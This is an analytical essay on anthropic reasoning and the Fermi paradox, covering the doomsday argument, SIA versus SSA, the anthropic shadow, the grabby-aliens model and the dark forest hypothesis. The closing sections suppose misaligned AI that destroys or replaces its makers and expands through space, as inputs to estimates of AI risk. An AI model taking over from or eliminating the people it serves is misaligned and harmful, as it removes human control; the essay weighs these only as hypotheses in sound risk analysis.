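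The estimate depends on whether we count years or births. If we count births, the 110 billion so far imply between 2.8 billion and 4.3 trillion more, which would take between 22 and 33,000 years at today's rate of about 130 million a year. Gott's method also leaves out everything else we know. For a 90-year-old woman, it gives an upper limit of 3,510 more years because it doesn't take human lifespans into account.

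### Changing the rule or the reference class

SIA cancels the doomsday argument exactly. Suppose a hypothesis predicts $N$ people in total and has a prior probability $\pi(N)$. SIA multiplies that probability by $N$, because more people could be you. Each particular place in the order of births then has a chance of $1/N$, so the result is proportional to

$$\pi(N) \times N \times \frac{1}{N} = \pi(N)$$

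Your place in the order of births is therefore no evidence of how many people will follow. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with showing this in 1994.

A supporter of SSA can try to avoid the argument by changing the reference class to exclude everyone born after us, so that we are not early in it. Adelstein calls this strangely parochial and doubts that it works. He imagines that Adam, the first human, has forgotten who and when he is, but knows that there will be either one human ever or ten billion. A voice then tells Adam that he is the first. This is strong evidence that he is the only human there will ever be, because he was certain to be first if there is only one and very unlikely to be first if there are ten billion.

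We have a better reason to exclude future people from the reference class if they will be radically different from us, as uploaded minds or machines might be. If we exclude them, the doomsday argument still predicts that few more people like us will live, but that prediction would hold whether humanity died out or gave way to these successors.

### Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead

Katja Grace found that SIA leads to a different doomsday argument, even though it seems to counter the original one. In *SIA doomsday*, published in March 2010, she imagines three possible worlds. Each has three planets that could pass through three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. In every world a filter lets only one planet through, but it acts at a different stage in each world.

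| Where the filter acts | Planets at stage 1 | Planets at our stage | Planets at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between stage 1 and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the worlds start out equally likely, SIA weights them by the number of planets at our stage, 1 to 1 to 3, which raises the probability that the filter is ahead from 33 to 60 per cent. With a million planets in each world, the weights would be 1 to 1 to a million, and the probability would be 99.9998 per cent.

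In the doomsday argument, the possible worlds differ in how many people come after us. SIA gives more weight to worlds with larger populations, and this exactly cancels the evidence for a small population that comes from our being early. In Grace's argument, the worlds differ in how many civilisations reach our stage, so nothing cancels the extra weight SIA gives to worlds where more of them do.

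In the earlier case, either zero or a million other civilisations reached our stage, and $q$, the chance that such a civilisation expands visibly, is either 0.1 or $10^{-8}$. Silence alone raised the probability of the low $q$ from 50 to about 67 per cent. SIA then multiplies the probability of each possibility by the number of civilisations at our stage, including our own.

| Others at our stage | Chance $q$ of visible expansion | Probability after silence | Civilisations at our stage | Probability after silence and SIA |
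|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 33.4% | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0 | $10^{-8}$ | 33.4% | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | practically 0% | 1,000,001 | practically 0% |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 33.1% | 1,000,001 | 99.9998% |

The low $q$ now has a probability of about 99.9999 per cent. An empty past and a severe late filter had explained the silence about equally well, and SIA nearly rules out the empty past. But a low $q$ still need not mean self-destruction.

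The effect is just as strong when the uncertainty is spread over many possibilities. In one of Xu's examples, the chance that a star produces a species like ours multiplied by the chance that such a species expands is $10^{-10}$. The first chance is spread evenly over orders of magnitude from $10^{-10}$ to 1, so the probability that it exceeds one in ten is 10 per cent. Under SIA this probability rises to 90 per cent, in which case the chance of expansion is below one in a billion. Xu notes that observation limits this effect, because such a high chance of producing species like ours would put many civilisations close to us.

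Hanson had long used SIA to reject the doomsday argument. In *Beware future filters*, he accepts Grace's point and says he has drastically increased his estimate of existential risk. He calculates that if even a tenth of the filter's orders of magnitude lie ahead, our chance of starting a visible expansion is less than 1 per cent. He still thinks almost all of the filter is probably behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, partly because the record of wars and pandemics suggests that a disaster that kills everyone is very unlikely. This view is hard to reconcile with full confidence in SIA, which would outweigh evidence of that strength.

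### Does SSA agree?

Grace later compared SIA with two other rules, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning, in her undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. Full non-indexical conditioning favours hypotheses under which someone is likely to have exactly your experiences, and it usually gives much the same answers as SIA. She concludes in her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that all three rules tend to increase the estimated size of future filters, so we should expect more danger even if we don't know which rule is right.

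Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. The next table applies different classes to her three worlds, assuming every planet has the same population at each stage it reaches.

| Rule and reference class | Probability that the filter is ahead, with 3 planets | With a million planets |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 33% | 33% |
| SIA | 60% | 99.9998% |
| SSA, observers at all three stages | 45% | 60% |
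| SSA, observers at our stage and later | 43% | 50% |
| SSA, observers at our stage only | 33% | 33% |

With equal populations, SSA raises the probability much less than SIA does. But a civilisation that had spread across a galaxy would probably have far more members than ours. If the last stage had a trillion times our population, SSA would also give 99.9998 per cent in the million-planet case whenever the reference class included that stage, because a typical observer would live at that stage unless a great many civilisations had stopped at ours. This is close to the original doomsday argument. The conclusion doesn't follow if the reference class contains only observers at our stage, so SSA and SIA agree less generally than Grace's summary suggests.

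### What we know about Earth and about time

*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objected to Grace's argument on the grounds that we know which planet we live on, so the number of civilisations elsewhere might seem irrelevant. The post later withdrew the objection. Suppose an early filter would leave life on only one of four planets, and a late filter would allow it on all four. The chance that Earth is inhabited is then one in four with the early filter and certain with the late one, so finding ourselves on Earth still favours the late filter by four to one.

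*SIA won't doom you*, by a critic who had at first accepted the argument, raises the stronger objection that every argument about the filter depends on when things happen. Even if many civilisations are at our stage *now*, that is no evidence about their chance of expanding, because none of them has had time to do it. The conclusion follows only if the existence of many now implies that there were also many long ago.

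In the toy case, if the million civilisations arise one after another and each expansion is visible at once, then even with a $q$ of 0.1 the first ten or so will see a silent sky before anyone expands. Counting them lowers the probability of the low $q$ only to 99.9989 per cent. But if all million reach our stage together, they all see a silent sky whatever $q$ is, and the probability returns to 50 per cent. There is no obvious reason for evolution on different planets to reach this stage at so nearly the same time, unless something made earlier civilisations impossible or kept them from being followed by others.

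### Simulated observers

Xu, whose essay draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that Grace's argument leaves out most of the observers that SIA would count. A civilisation that spread across a galaxy could run computer simulations of earlier civilisations. If the simulated people were conscious and saw a world like ours, they would be in our situation too. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, those that can run them almost never run many, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

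SIA strongly favours the third because that hypothesis predicts the most observers like us. Xu and Shulman suppose that an expanding civilisation produces a trillion times as many simulated observers per galaxy as there would be natural ones if every civilisation stopped at our stage. SIA would then favour expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. It would favour worlds where civilisations succeed often enough for someone to use nearly all the available resources, but would not strongly favour any success rate above that level over another.

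To add this to the toy case, suppose that if any civilisation expands, the region ends up with a trillion simulated civilisations that see a silent sky. The expected numbers are 100 billion in the first row of the table, 10,000 in the second, a trillion in the third and about 10 billion in the fourth. The third row is possible again because simulated people see whatever sky the simulation shows them. The probability of the low $q$ falls from 99.9999 per cent to about 1 per cent.

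This removes SIA's support for the claim that technological species usually fail, but it doesn't necessarily remove the threat to us. If we assume that we are not simulated, simulated observers no longer count in the comparison, and Grace's conclusion follows again. If we are simulated, our world may end early, because simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would take far more computation than simulating one planet. Someone who cares about the long-run future may also have reason to plan as if we are not simulated, since our choices would probably matter far more in that case.

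Xu and Shulman claim only that anyone who uses SIA to reach Grace's conclusion should also accept theirs. They do not endorse SIA itself. It is uncertain whether simulations could be conscious, but under SIA even a small chance of a trillion times as many observers outweighs that uncertainty.

### Is SIA believable?

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the choice to two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One predicts a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other predicts a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. SIA implies that she is right, and that the second theory would still be a billion times more likely after an experiment that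 counted against it by a thousand to one.

If the universe might be infinite, SIA favors any hypothesis with infinitely many observers in our situation, however improbable it was to begin with, over every finite one. Adelstein accepts this, and also thinks SIA gives us strong reason to believe that every possible person exists. He argues this is less strange than it sounds, because some philosophers already hold views that might imply it, such as David Lewis's theory that all possible worlds are real.

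Adelstein points out that an infinite universe would also weaken Grace's argument. It would contain infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether the filter was early or late, so counting them would not favour a late filter under SIA. We could instead compare how common such civilisations are, for instance per billion galaxies, and this would again favour a late filter. But SIA as stated doesn't include a rule for comparing densities, and we would need a separate argument to choose one.

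The main defence of SIA is that its rivals have worse consequences. Adelstein describes a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47. If it doesn't, humanity will survive and eventually have 1,000 times as many members as it has had so far. Before the draw, the chance of a 47 is 2 per cent. Under SSA with all humans in the reference class, our early position raises it to 95 per cent, even though the device is fair and has not yet run. Bostrom had earlier devised a similar case in which Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The same reasoning implies that Adam can be confident the deer will appear.

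Bostrom accepts Adam's reasoning for someone in such an unusual position, but adds that it doesn't imply Adam's plan would *cause* the deer to appear. Adelstein finds this absurd, because the probability of a future event shouldn't depend on how many people would live after it. SIA avoids this problem for future events, because the effect of having more people exactly cancels the effect of being early, but it doesn't avoid it for past events. If a card game a century ago determined whether the universe would contain many people or few, SIA could make us confident that somebody drew an extraordinary series of hands. Adelstein replies that we often accept improbable past events because they explain what we see now, as when we believe that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. But the evidence for Caesar's crossing includes written accounts that anyone can examine. The only evidence for the card game's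 outcome is the existence of the person asking, and SIA's critics dispute whether that counts as the same kind of evidence.

SSA can be presumptuous too. Adelstein imagines archaeologists who find good evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us. A follower of SSA would have to tell them their data were probably wrong, because if so many people had come before us, our being born so late would be surprising. Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022), also concludes that SIA is the better rule and that we should consider accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

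These cases count against SSA more than they support SIA, and someone who is unsure can give each rule some weight. If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that SIA was right and otherwise made no adjustment, the low $q$ in the toy case would have a probability of about 70 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without SIA. If you thought the chance was 50 per cent, the probability would be about 83 per cent. Reaching 99.9999 per cent therefore requires near certainty about SIA, which is disputed, as well as the assumptions about time and simulations.

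Even a decisive case for SIA might not end doomsday arguments. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) considers one based on people's influence instead of their birth order. If humanity lasts for millions of years, the people alive now may be among the most influential who will ever live, because they live at such a crucial time. It seems unlikely in advance that any of us would be in that small group, which is a reason to think humanity will not last that long. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the main flaw of the birth-order argument, but he doesn't think we have to accept its conclusion.

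### The anthropic shadow

Observation selection might also distort what we learn from past disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that historical records make us underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur, because survivors never find such a catastrophe in their own past.

In their example, there is a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption in each period, and life survives an eruption one time in ten. A planet that still has life has probably had unusually few eruptions. If $p$ is the chance of an eruption and $q_s$ the chance of surviving one, the frequency that survivors should expect to see is

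$$p_0 = \frac{p\,q_s}{1-p+p\,q_s}$$

With these figures, the frequency in the record is one in 11, and the true rate is 5.5 times that. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that if an event is certain to kill everyone, we should have no confidence in estimates of its rate based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but not the conclusion. The formula describes what record survivors should expect to see, given the true rate of eruptions. We know the record and want to infer the rate, so we also have to consider that surviving this long would be very unlikely if eruptions were frequent.

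Suppose a planet has had two eruptions in 22 periods and survived both, and we want to compare a true rate of one in two with a rate of one in 11. Thomas separates the evidence into two parts:

- Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely at the lower rate.
- Given that the planet survived, a record of two eruptions is about 15 times more likely at the *higher* rate.

Together, they favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to one. We would get the same ratio from two heads in 22 coin tosses if we knew that the chance of heads was either one in two or one in 11. The chance of surviving an eruption does not affect the result, because once we know that there were two eruptions, the chance of surviving both is the same whatever the underlying rate. The argument for the shadow is based on only the second part of the evidence.

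To show that the observers' own survival does not change this, Thomas compares Jack, who lives on the planet, with Jill, who studies it from Mars and was never in danger. Only Jill could have found that everyone on the planet had died. But both know the same history, and Thomas argues that what they should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what else they might have seen. Jack can therefore infer a low rate from the planet's long survival if Jill can.

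Thomas makes the same reply to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who worried that survival might bias their upper bound on the natural extinction rate. Even if humans needed a long, safe period before they could study their own past, having had one is still evidence that extinction is rare. He also reconsiders a 2005 paper in which Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to estimate the rate of cosmic disasters that would destroy whole regions of space, without relying on the Earth's survival. They concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that such disasters happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years. When Thomas counts our survival as evidence, the figure becomes 4.5 billion years, so correcting for the anthropic shadow had raised the upper limit on the rate of these disasters.

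Whether the effects cancel depends on why we are looking at this planet. Thomas discusses a researcher who finds ten 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet. If he sought out people of that age, he can learn almost nothing about the diet from their survival. If he chose them when they were young and all ten reached 100, he can learn a lot. Jill is like the researcher in the second case, since she would have studied the neighbouring planet whatever happened to it.

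For disasters long before there were observers, our position could be more like the first. Suppose billions of planets started out like the Earth, and observers appear only after four billion years. Under SSA, every observer then has a past without a fatal disaster, whatever the disaster rate, so survival is no evidence about the rate and the shadow returns. Under SIA, a high rate would leave fewer observers in our situation, so survival is still evidence of a low rate and the two effects cancel. The same choice arises with the early filter. Someone who thinks our existence is weak evidence about how easily life begins has a similar reason to doubt that the Earth's survival shows ancient disasters are rare.

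The years since 1945 do not raise this problem, because people have been alive to observe all of them. Under both rules, survival through that period is evidence against a very high annual risk, although under SSA the doomsday argument also applies. Thomas's reasoning also applies to near misses. If historians agreed that the world had come close to a fatal nuclear war five times in 81 years, we should estimate the rate of such crises at about one every 16 years, without raising it to account for crises that would have left nobody to count them.

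## What if expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us?

Observation selection may also explain why we see nobody. If an expanding civilisation keeps others from arising in the space it occupies, every new species arises in unoccupied space. So we would find our neighbourhood empty even if others had already filled much of the universe.

### How much warning an expansion gives

Suppose an expansion begins at one point and spreads in all directions at speed $v$. After a time $t$, light from its origin has filled a sphere of radius $ct$, and the expansion itself has filled a sphere of radius $vt$. Volume grows as the cube of the radius. In static space, the share of the lit volume that nobody has yet overrun is therefore

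$$1-\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^3$$

Only observers in this outer shell can see the expansion coming.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Share of the lit volume not yet overrun | Warning at a distance of a billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 9 billion years |
| 50% | 87.5% | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 27% | 111 million years |
| 99% | 3% | 10 million years |

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concludes that a search for expanding civilisations could succeed only in a tiny window, after light from the first expansion reaches us and before the expansion itself does. But the window would not be tiny if the civilisation expanded at half the speed of light.

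Suppose that light from an average of ten expansions has had time to reach a given place. If they spread at 99 per cent of light speed, about 9.7 of them would already have arrived on average, so the chance that the place is still unreached is only 0.006 per cent. Observers in the few unreached places would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no expansions. At half light speed, 29 per cent of places would still be unreached, but only 0.016 per cent of the observers there would see none. If visible expansions are common, our empty sky therefore suggests that they are very fast.

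Expansion might also be patchy. Naudé describes a "percolation" model in which colonists fill some regions densely and leave large voids between them, with Earth in one of the voids. This could explain why nobody has come here, but we should still be able to see the crowded regions if their inhabitants use much of the starlight.

### The grabby-aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson built a model around this selection effect. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the space it occupies and keeps others from arising there. All other civilisations are "quiet", including those that die out early, those that stay at home and, so far, our own.

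The model has three parameters. Two of them describe when grabby civilisations begin. The chance that one has begun in a given galaxy-sized volume by time $t$ after the Big Bang, if nobody has taken the volume first, grows as

$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

The power $n$ reflects the number of hard steps, which Hanson and co-authors estimate from Earth's history. Earth's expected remaining habitable time suggests about 4 steps, but the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about 12. They use 6 as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

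The timescale $k$ comes from today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Under the model's assumptions, if humanity's descendants ever become grabby, they will do so within about ten million years, which is negligible on this scale. Our date is then a sample from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. The inference works even if we never become grabby, just as someone on a strange planet who can tell that she could jump 1.3 metres, instead of her usual half metre, learns something about its gravity without jumping.

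The paper estimates the last parameter, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. In its simulations, they hold a third to a half of the universe when a typical new one begins, and the volumes they control, where visible, would usually look much larger than the full Moon. With expansion at half the speed of light and a power of 6, at least three quarters of new grabby civilisations could already see another. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly with our seeing none, and the paper concludes that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

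### Why humanity looks early

We could fit all three parameters and still have no reason to believe that grabby civilisations exist. The paper's main evidence for them is that humanity seems to have appeared very early.

About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is about a million times as likely to produce an advanced species. Most such species should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and co-authors calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

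Grabby civilisations would make it much less surprising that humanity appeared so early. If they will soon fill the universe, they will prevent the vast majority of species that would otherwise have arisen later. Among the species that do arise, one that appears 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is fairly ordinary.

In the model with these fits, grabby civilisations already control an estimated 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand from Earth, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If we stayed at home, others would take at least twice as long to reach us.

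The model also implies a weaker Great Filter. One grabby civilisation per million galaxies would mean roughly 100,000 in a region with as many galaxies as the observable universe. Very roughly one star in $10^{17}$ would then produce an expanding civilisation, instead of one in $10^{22}$. That is still an enormous filter, and the model doesn't determine how much of it lies ahead of us.

### What quiet civilisations would imply about us

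That depends on how many quiet civilisations there are for each grabby one. In the model, every grabby civilisation starts out quiet, so if there are $R$ quiet civilisations for each grabby one, a quiet one has a $1/R$ chance of becoming grabby. The table gives the value of $R$ needed to expect one other quiet civilisation, assuming a power of 6 and, where it matters, a lifetime of a million years.

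| Where and when the other civilisation exists | Quiet civilisations needed per grabby one |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere we could in principle see | More than 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time in the past | More than 10,000 |
| In our galaxy and active now | More than 10 million |

The numbers are so high because grabby civilisations are rare. The Milky Way has as many stars as about a thousand average galaxies, so if one average galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilisation, the Milky Way has about one chance in a thousand of doing so. For us to expect one quiet civilisation in our galaxy, past or future, there would have to be about a thousand quiet civilisations for each grabby one. The required ratio is higher still if we count only civilisations that have already existed.

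If you expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, the model implies that a species like ours has at most about a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming grabby. Some species might choose not to expand, but Hanson and co-authors point out that many others would die out or become permanently limited. It is therefore hard to be optimistic about both finding neighbours and our own future.

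The astrophysicist Avi Loeb took the result to mean that our chance is below one in 10,000. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that this inference is backwards. If nobody else ever arose in our galaxy, 10,000 is an upper limit on the ratio $R$, and our chances may be high. The model does not estimate $R$. One of its authors asked his Twitter followers about humanity's prospects, and their median answer corresponded to a ratio of about 2.5.

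Finding an ancient ruin left by another civilisation from our galaxy would be bad news, much like finding independent life on Mars. The chance that our galaxy has had at least one predecessor is about 10 per cent with a ratio of 1,000 and 0.025 per cent with a ratio of 2.5, so a ruin would favour the higher ratio by about 380 to one. We learn much less from finding no ruins, because a galaxy with no predecessors is likely under both ratios and we have hardly begun to look.

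A misaligned AI that replaced its makers and expanded would also count as grabby, so a low $R$ would be good news only for those who expect humans to stay in control or would be happy with whatever replaced them.

### What a search would say about survival

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, use a similar model to ask how SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, affects the chance $q$ that a species like ours expands. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which such species appear and $v$ the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed. The number of young civilisations in our position is then proportional to

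$$\gamma\, e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}$$

where $s$ is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space that nobody has taken. Olson and Ord spread the probability of $\gamma$ evenly over a huge number of orders of magnitude. Summing over all its values gives approximately

$$\int_0^\infty \gamma\, e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,\frac{d\gamma}{\gamma} = \frac{1}{q v^3 s}$$

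So SIA divides the probability of each value of $q$ by $q$, and the probability of each value of $v$ by $v^3$. There is more room for species like ours when few species expand, or when they expand slowly. Someone who thought the chance of expanding was equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent should become 99 per cent confident in the lower figure. Someone evenly split between top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed should become 99.9 per cent confident in the slower one.

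If astronomers surveyed the whole visible universe and found no expansions, we would multiply the expression by $e^{-\gamma q (1-v^3) s}$, the chance that none is in view. The terms in $v^3$ cancel and the total becomes $1/(qs)$. We would therefore return to our prior beliefs about speed but remain as pessimistic about $q$. The survey would show that expansions are rare but not why, and under SIA, a larger number of species at our stage would still be more likely.

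A partial survey has a smaller effect. If a survey could detect half of the expansions in view and found none, the probability of the slower speed would fall from 99.9 to 63 per cent. If it could detect only 1 per cent of them, the probability would fall to 98.5 per cent. Olson and Ord don't estimate how complete present observations are. The waste-heat surveys of galaxies covered only a small part of the visible universe, although expansions as large as those in Hanson's model might be hard to miss.

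In their analysis, only the observation that humanity has successfully begun to expand would restore the original estimate of $q$, and that would come too late to guide us. They also propose an earlier test. Because SIA implies low expansion speeds, they expect projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send tiny probes at a fifth of light speed, to run into unforeseen difficulties. If very fast travel instead looked practical, they think this would discredit the pessimism about survival too. The test is indirect, since a probe reaching a nearby star wouldn't show that a civilisation could spread between galaxies at the same speed.

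They also argue that SIA makes every independent danger that all species face look worse. This is true only of dangers that stop expansion, so it doesn't apply to an AI that replaces its makers and then expands. Xu's objection about simulated observers also applies here.

### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby-aliens model in 2022 with eight uncertain parameters, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, and the share of civilisations that become grabby. He started from bullish, balanced and bearish views of how common intelligent life is, then updated each on when humanity appeared and on the fact that we see no alien civilisations, using different rules for anthropic reasoning.

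| Rule | Probability that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| SIA | Below 0.1% from all three starting points |
| SSA, observers in civilisations that are not grabby | 64% to 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% to 95% |

Under SIA, Cook finds it almost certain that many grabby civilisations exist in the part of the universe we could eventually influence. Under SSA, which favours hypotheses that make us typical, he is about 85 per cent confident that there are none. Hanson and co-authors had in effect used SSA to reach the opposite conclusion.

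The results differ because two things could make our early date typical. Grabby civilisations could prevent later species from arising, or planets of long-lived stars could be unable to produce advanced life. Cook's SSA calculation favours the second explanation. If he assumes that these planets can support advanced life, SSA also favours grabby civilisations.

In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replies that Cook's starting assumptions already leaned towards few hard steps and short-lived planets. Cook's three versions of them had medians of 0, 1 and 3 hard steps, and the median for the longest habitable lifetime was about 10 billion years. When Cook raised that lifetime median to 500 billion years, it still fell to 7 billion after the calculation. Hanson attributes this to cases with too few grabby civilisations to set a deadline, which made up 60 per cent of the probability.

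Hanson is right that a deadline set by grabby civilisations would remove most of the reason to think planets stay habitable only briefly. But there is such a deadline only if grabby civilisations are common, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to support. Our early date could therefore be explained by grabby civilisations, few hard steps or short habitable lifetimes, and we need other evidence to decide among them. Studies of planets around red dwarfs, the most numerous long-lived stars, could help.

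### What critics dispute

The astronomer David Kipping prefers the explanation that red dwarfs are unsuitable. According to *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, he also doubts that hard steps exist and complains that no experiment could refute expansion at nearly the speed of light. He suggests that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours after a few billion years, but that intelligent species rarely become grabby.

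Hanson answers that this would be terrible news for us, because intelligence would have arisen on so many planets that its chance of expanding would have to be minuscule. Kipping could still be right, but then there would be a severe late filter, which the grabby-aliens model avoids. Hanson also replies that engineering will teach us how fast ships can go long before we meet anyone. Kipping's complaint still has some force, because the model uses the empty sky to estimate that speed, so the same empty sky can't also count as evidence for the model.

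Loeb objects that such speeds need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. The energy seems manageable for a small probe. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to half light speed takes about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ joules, roughly what humanity uses in two hours, although in practice launching it and stopping it at its destination would take far more energy. Shielding is harder to judge because nobody has sent anything through intergalactic space at such speeds.

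Ivliev questions whether expansion has to be visible. If it were subtle, the empty sky would no longer rule out slow expansion. The model would still limit how common such civilisations could be, as long as we could tell whether we were inside one's territory. Hanson and co-authors also consider subtle expansion, and suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders in the sky where a changed region meets an untouched one.

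*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) opposes the model on anthropic grounds. One anthropic difficulty is that grabby civilisations would probably have far more members than young ones, so it seems odd that we belong to a young one. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* offers a possible answer, which is that most civilisations soon create an AI that eliminates sentient life, so most sentient beings live in young civilisations. The AI would have to act quickly, because a civilisation that stayed sentient while it filled even a few thousand star systems could have more members than all its ancestors put together.

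### Meeting an expanding machine civilisation

Hanson and co-authors leave open whether expansions that meet would fight or settle on a peaceful border. If Earth's descendants had expanded too, each side might hold many galaxies and have had advanced technology for millions of years. If we were still on one planet, we would be at the mercy of the newcomers. Naudé quotes the geographer Jared Diamond's warning that aliens might kill, displace or enslave us, as people have done to unfamiliar humans and apes.

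Naudé expects the newcomers to be machines and argues that people have neglected the danger, which would remain even if we learned to align our own AI. One of his arguments uses the "dark forest" hypothesis from a novel by Liu Cixin. A civilisation can't be sure of another's intentions, and a weak neighbour may suddenly become powerful, so each has a reason to hide and to destroy any other it finds. In Naudé's game, Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien civilisation that hears us can reply, stay silent or strike. Striking removes a possible future threat while the other choices bring no gain, so the aliens strike, and Earth should stay silent.

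The result depends on treating a strike as free. Suppose that it is worth $g$ to the attacker but has a chance $r$ of provoking retaliation that would cost $D$. It then pays only if

$$g > rD$$

If a civilisation would lose a million times more by being destroyed than it would gain from a strike, a one-in-a-million chance of fatal retaliation is enough to deter it. Naudé acknowledges that a strike could reveal the attacker's location. But if leaving a neighbour alone is also dangerous, the attacker has to compare the two risks, and the game doesn't determine which is larger.

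Hiding would not protect us from a grabby civilisation either, because such a civilisation takes every place it reaches, whether or not anyone there has broadcast. The Earth is also poorly hidden, since the oxygen in its air has been a possible sign of life for about two billion years.

His other argument is that finite resources, natural selection and the fear of being overtaken all push civilisations to expand. This fits the grabby-aliens model much better but conflicts with the dark forest, since a civilisation that openly fills thousands of galaxies isn't hiding. Naudé acknowledges that both arguments may project human motives onto machines. Artificial minds might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other, and they might explore with remote sensing and make whatever they need at home.

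A message from another civilisation could be dangerous even if its senders never came here. Naudé mentions a program that takes over the computers that run it, or instructions for a bomb disguised as something useful. Matthew Barnett estimates a 0.1 to 0.2 per cent chance that the search for extraterrestrial signals will directly cause human extinction in the next thousand years, though he says the estimate is not robust. Astronomers could reduce this danger by refusing to run unknown programs or build unknown devices.

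Naudé concludes that we should speed up AI development, keep the economy growing and put more effort into explaining the silence. The advice about AI doesn't follow from the timescales he cites, because he expects an encounter in about 500 million years. In two of the scenarios that Hanson and co-authors simulated, the chance of a meeting reaches 1 per cent only after 6 million and 19 million years, which averages about one in 6 million and one in 19 million per century. Considering only the danger of such a meeting, delaying advanced AI by a century would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing control of our own machines by one in a million.

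## How far should these arguments change estimates of AI risk?

Whether such a delay would be worthwhile depends on how likely we are to lose control of our machines. Several writers have tried to learn something about that from the silent sky, but it helps to separate three outcomes of advanced AI:

- a catastrophe that leaves silence, in which AI helps to destroy its makers and the machines then stop, stay at home or spread without visible effects
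- misaligned expansion, in which a misaligned AI takes control and spreads visibly through space
- endorsed expansion, in which the founders, or successors they would approve of, spread visibly through space

A species could also survive quietly, or die of something unrelated to AI.

### What silence does to each outcome

An AI that filled a galaxy should be visible, and nobody has seen one. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* treats this as substantial evidence for assigning AI a smaller share of total existential risk. The post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* also relies on the fact that no such AI has reached us. A reader asked in reply whether an AI that destroyed its makers would be any more likely to expand than a civilisation that had avoided destruction. If not, the lack of visible expansion is equally strong evidence against civilisations surviving and expanding, as people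 would want ours to do.

The earlier toy case, with zero or a million predecessors and a $q$ of 0.1 or $10^{-8}$, illustrates this numerically, though its numbers are not estimates. We split the 0.1 into 0.06 for misaligned expansion and 0.04 for endorsed expansion, and treat the low $q$ as zero. We also assume that AI catastrophes account for a tenth of the cases without visible expansion, whatever $q$ is.

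| Outcome for a species like ours | Before silence | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned expansion | 3% | 2.0% |
| Endorsed expansion | 2% | 1.3% |
| AI catastrophe that leaves silence | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| Anything else without visible expansion | 85.5% | 87.0% |

Both kinds of expansion become a third less likely, and their ratio stays at 3 to 2. With a million predecessors and the high $q$, about 60,000 misaligned AIs and 40,000 endorsed civilisations would be expanding, and either group alone would be impossible to miss. The sky would look the same if the 0.1 were split into 0.01 misaligned and 0.09 endorsed, so silence is not evidence here about how hard it is to control a powerful AI.

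The total risk of an AI catastrophe, whether or not it leads to visible expansion, falls from 12.5 to 11.7 per cent. It falls because silence shifts probability from visible expansion, where misaligned AI accounts for 60 per cent of cases, to outcomes without it, where AI causes only 10 per cent. If AI caused more than 60 per cent of the cases without visible expansion, silence would slightly raise the total.

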